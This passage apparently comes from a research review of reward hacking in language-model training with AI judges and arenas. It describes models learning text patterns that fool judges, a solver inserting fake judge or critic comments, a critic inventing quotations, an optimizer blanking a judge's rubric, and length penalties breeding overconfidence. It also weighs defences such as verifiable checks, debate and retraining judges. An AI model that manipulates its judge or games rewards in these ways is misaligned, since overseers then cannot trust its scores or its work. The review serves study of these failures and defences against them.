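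An arena judge usually compares whole answers, which avoids the problem of an incomplete checklist but doesn't prevent hacking, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the large open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold" judge in place of people. They trained smaller judges on its labels, then trained chat models with rewards from the smaller judges.

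Training with judges that gave a score directly led to the familiar overoptimization. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the chat models learned a fixed pattern of text that misled the judge without serving the user's request. Their gold scores rose and stayed high, which looked like a fix for overoptimization, but the researchers found the pattern when they read the answers. It also misled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as judge, a model built from Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

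The gold judge's instructions already included a rule against answers written to manipulate it, so a larger judge from another company may also fail to detect the manipulation. A person who had asked for a story would probably reject such an answer at a glance.

### When the model's own habits fill the data

A habit can also spread when no judge likes it. In an arena that trains a model on its own answers, the judge can choose only among answers the model wrote. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can strengthen a habit that appears in good answers but doesn't make them better.

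Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning AI or a poor answer that didn't. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them, and the best and worst answers for each prompt became a preference pair.

Between two otherwise similar answers, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of its preference pairs only the chosen answer contained the keyword, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Twenty people who judged answers to 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. Training on GPT-4.1's pairs, with either PPO or DPO, raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to nearly 100%.

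An unbiased reward model didn't prevent this. The researchers used each of four outside reward models to pick the best of several answers. All four preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. The keyword still became more common as the number of answers to choose from grew, because the good answers were the ones that contained it. If a model rarely writes a good answer without a certain habit, even a fair judge will mostly pick answers that have it.

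Picking the best of 16 answers raised the keyword's share from 11% to 33% even when answers with the keyword were only slightly better. The share didn't rise when answers with and without it were equally good. Models without the habit could also learn it from the pairs. After PPO with a reward model trained on those pairs, the keyword's share rose from 10% to 21% for Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% for Llama-3.2-3B.

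Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked habit to quality and leave open whether ordinary training produces such a link. A milder version seems plausible in a public arena. If the strongest models happen to end their answers with an offer of further help, votes for their better advice will also favour the offer, even if the models don't intend this.

### Correcting one bias can feed another

When developers notice that a reward favours long answers, they often subtract something for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else such a correction changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, using this reward:

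reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times at each of three λ values: 0, 4 and 8. Raising λ from 0, which means no penalty, to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

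Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Dropping qualifications such as "I'm not certain" makes an answer shorter and more confident, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The runs without a penalty kept their original accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused the loss. The shift towards confidence may not explain all of the loss, since a model that writes less may also have less room to work out an answer.

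A length penalty might also encourage agreement. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and prompt. But sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training runs.

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that went too far or moved the bias to another trait, even if the testers know every answer's true quality. The difference may appear only in the new answers the model writes after training. Among 30 published works on correcting these biases, the researchers found none that measured enough other traits in those new answers to rule out that the bias had moved.

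### Adding a critic

Debate here means that a second player points out flaws before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested it at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the problems' known answers to measure accuracy but kept them out of the rewards the judge gave.

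In the ordinary runs, a solver wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. This reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver had learned to insert comments written to look like they came from the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

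In the debate runs, the same model also played a critic that read the solution and argued against it. If the solver received a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25. Accuracy now stayed near its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the final answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and checking answers with a program.

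Part of the extra stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the ordinary runs' learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. That could delay hacking, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak. The researchers don't report an ordinary run slowed by the same amount.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and misreadings. Letting the solver reply in a further round improved the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite a concurrent experiment by Wells and others in which the solver became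 more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

### How closely do these experiments resemble an arena?

DPO on fixed pairs carries different risks from training against a live judge. With fixed pairs, all the judging is done before training begins. The target model can exaggerate whatever the pairs favour, as the spread of the "AI" keyword shows, but it gets no feedback on new tricks. A live judge, or a reward model used with PPO, scores new answers throughout training. When a rare trick succeeds, the model uses it more often, so the trick has more chances to be rewarded again.

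| Experiment | Method of judging | Weakness planted on purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Live | Yes, in the judge |
| Lyu and colleagues | Live | Yes, in the model |
| Hahm and colleagues | Fixed pairs (DPO) and live (PPO) | Yes, in the model |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Live | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Live | No |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Live | No, but with an added length penalty |
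| Kenton and colleagues | Live | No |

In all seven experiments, the judge mainly assessed the target model's own answers. Similarly, in ArenaRL and NVIDIA's recipes, a judge or reward model repeatedly compares new answers from the target model, so the results probably apply most directly to these methods.

Arena Learning differs more from the experiments. It ran only three rounds, and opponents wrote most of the answers in its DPO pairs, so the target model's own habits had little chance to spread through them, much less than the opponents' habits had. The PPO stage is closer, because a reward model that had learned from the judge scored the target model's new answers. Repeated DPO would fall between the two cases, because each round would give the model one chance to discover a new trick and have it reinforced.

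Public arena votes usually reach a developer long after the model has answered, so they resemble fixed pairs. They become more like a live judge when a company keeps testing new private versions and training on the results. The thumbs-up signal behind the withdrawn GPT-4o update was even more like a live judge.

Comparing answers in pairs, as arenas do, doesn't obviously stop a model from hacking the judge. In a preliminary trial, Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose between two solutions instead of assessing one, hoping that a correct solution would help it recognise an incorrect one. The model hacked this judge faster, because the judge's choice depended on more than correctness. The trial covered only mathematics, where a correct answer exists, so it doesn't show whether pairwise judging is also worse for open-ended requests.

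### How well do the remedies work?

**Checks with a verifiable answer** have the strongest support. In the debate experiment, training with a program that checked final answers produced a better model than training with either version of the judge. But such checks also make errors. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the 226,000 mathematics answers that a checker had rejected were correct. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark, an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests.

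A developer might use a reliable check only occasionally to save money. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, running such a check every tenth step reduced the effect of weaker exploits, but preventing a complete collapse required one every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the text that triggered the false reward.

A check can also overrule the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rewrote another's instructions to improve its scores. In an early version, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output and recorded a default 3 out of 5 for everything. That happened to be closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions. Wahi now lets mechanical checks override a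 model's approval. This is a field report on small test sets, and no model weights changed, but a training arena could use the same rule. A program could reject the answer that recommends a nonexistent compiler option even if the judge prefers it, though it couldn't determine which five suggestions are most useful.

**Limits on drift** have less support. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty, the usual limit, didn't improve results, so they left it out. Hahm and colleagues kept a weak penalty in PPO and the usual β of 0.1 in DPO, and the keyword still spread to nearly every answer. A stronger penalty would slow both the spread and the learning.

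Stopping early is another way to limit drift, if the developer can tell when to stop. The training judge's score keeps rising, so it can't show when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. In all four runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The method doesn't require an outside judge, but most arenas lack the rubric it depends on.

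Hahm and colleagues **refreshed the judge** over five rounds, each time retraining their reward model with added pairs from the latest model. The keyword spread just as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It slowed in the fourth and spread much less in the fifth, but by then the answers were also improving more slowly. Retraining took several rounds to work because once almost every answer contains the keyword, both answers in a new pair usually do. Such pairs give no evidence for or against the keyword and only gradually dilute the old ones.

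A developer can also retrain the judge on the tricks that fooled it. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, this reduced the average number of false approvals in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. The evidence for all such defences is narrow, because only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

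**Debate** did well in one large experiment in mathematics, where a critic can point to a specific mistake. For open-ended requests, the judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one, which Kenton and colleagues name as the main open question. The model also needs more training steps to reach its peak with debate.

If human voters who had no part in training prefer the new model to the old one in blind battles, the gain isn't limited to the training judge's preferences. Frick and colleagues used this test on their nine DPO-trained models, and four were no better than the model they had started from. Running a few hundred battles at intervals during training could reveal a large decline that doesn't appear in the judge's score.

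Arena votes are a limited measure of quality because they also reflect voters' bias and noise. Lamparth and colleagues point out that an arena result gives some indication of whether a model has improved overall, but doesn't show whether one bias has replaced another. To find that out, a developer would also need to track the length of the new answers, their stated confidence and their agreement with the user, and check the facts in a sample of them.

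The test also becomes less reliable the more a developer uses it to choose between versions of a model. A developer who tries 27 versions and keeps the one that voters like best is selecting for the voters' biases, even if none of the votes entered the training data. A final set of votes avoids this if it comes from people and prompts that influenced neither the training nor the choice of version.
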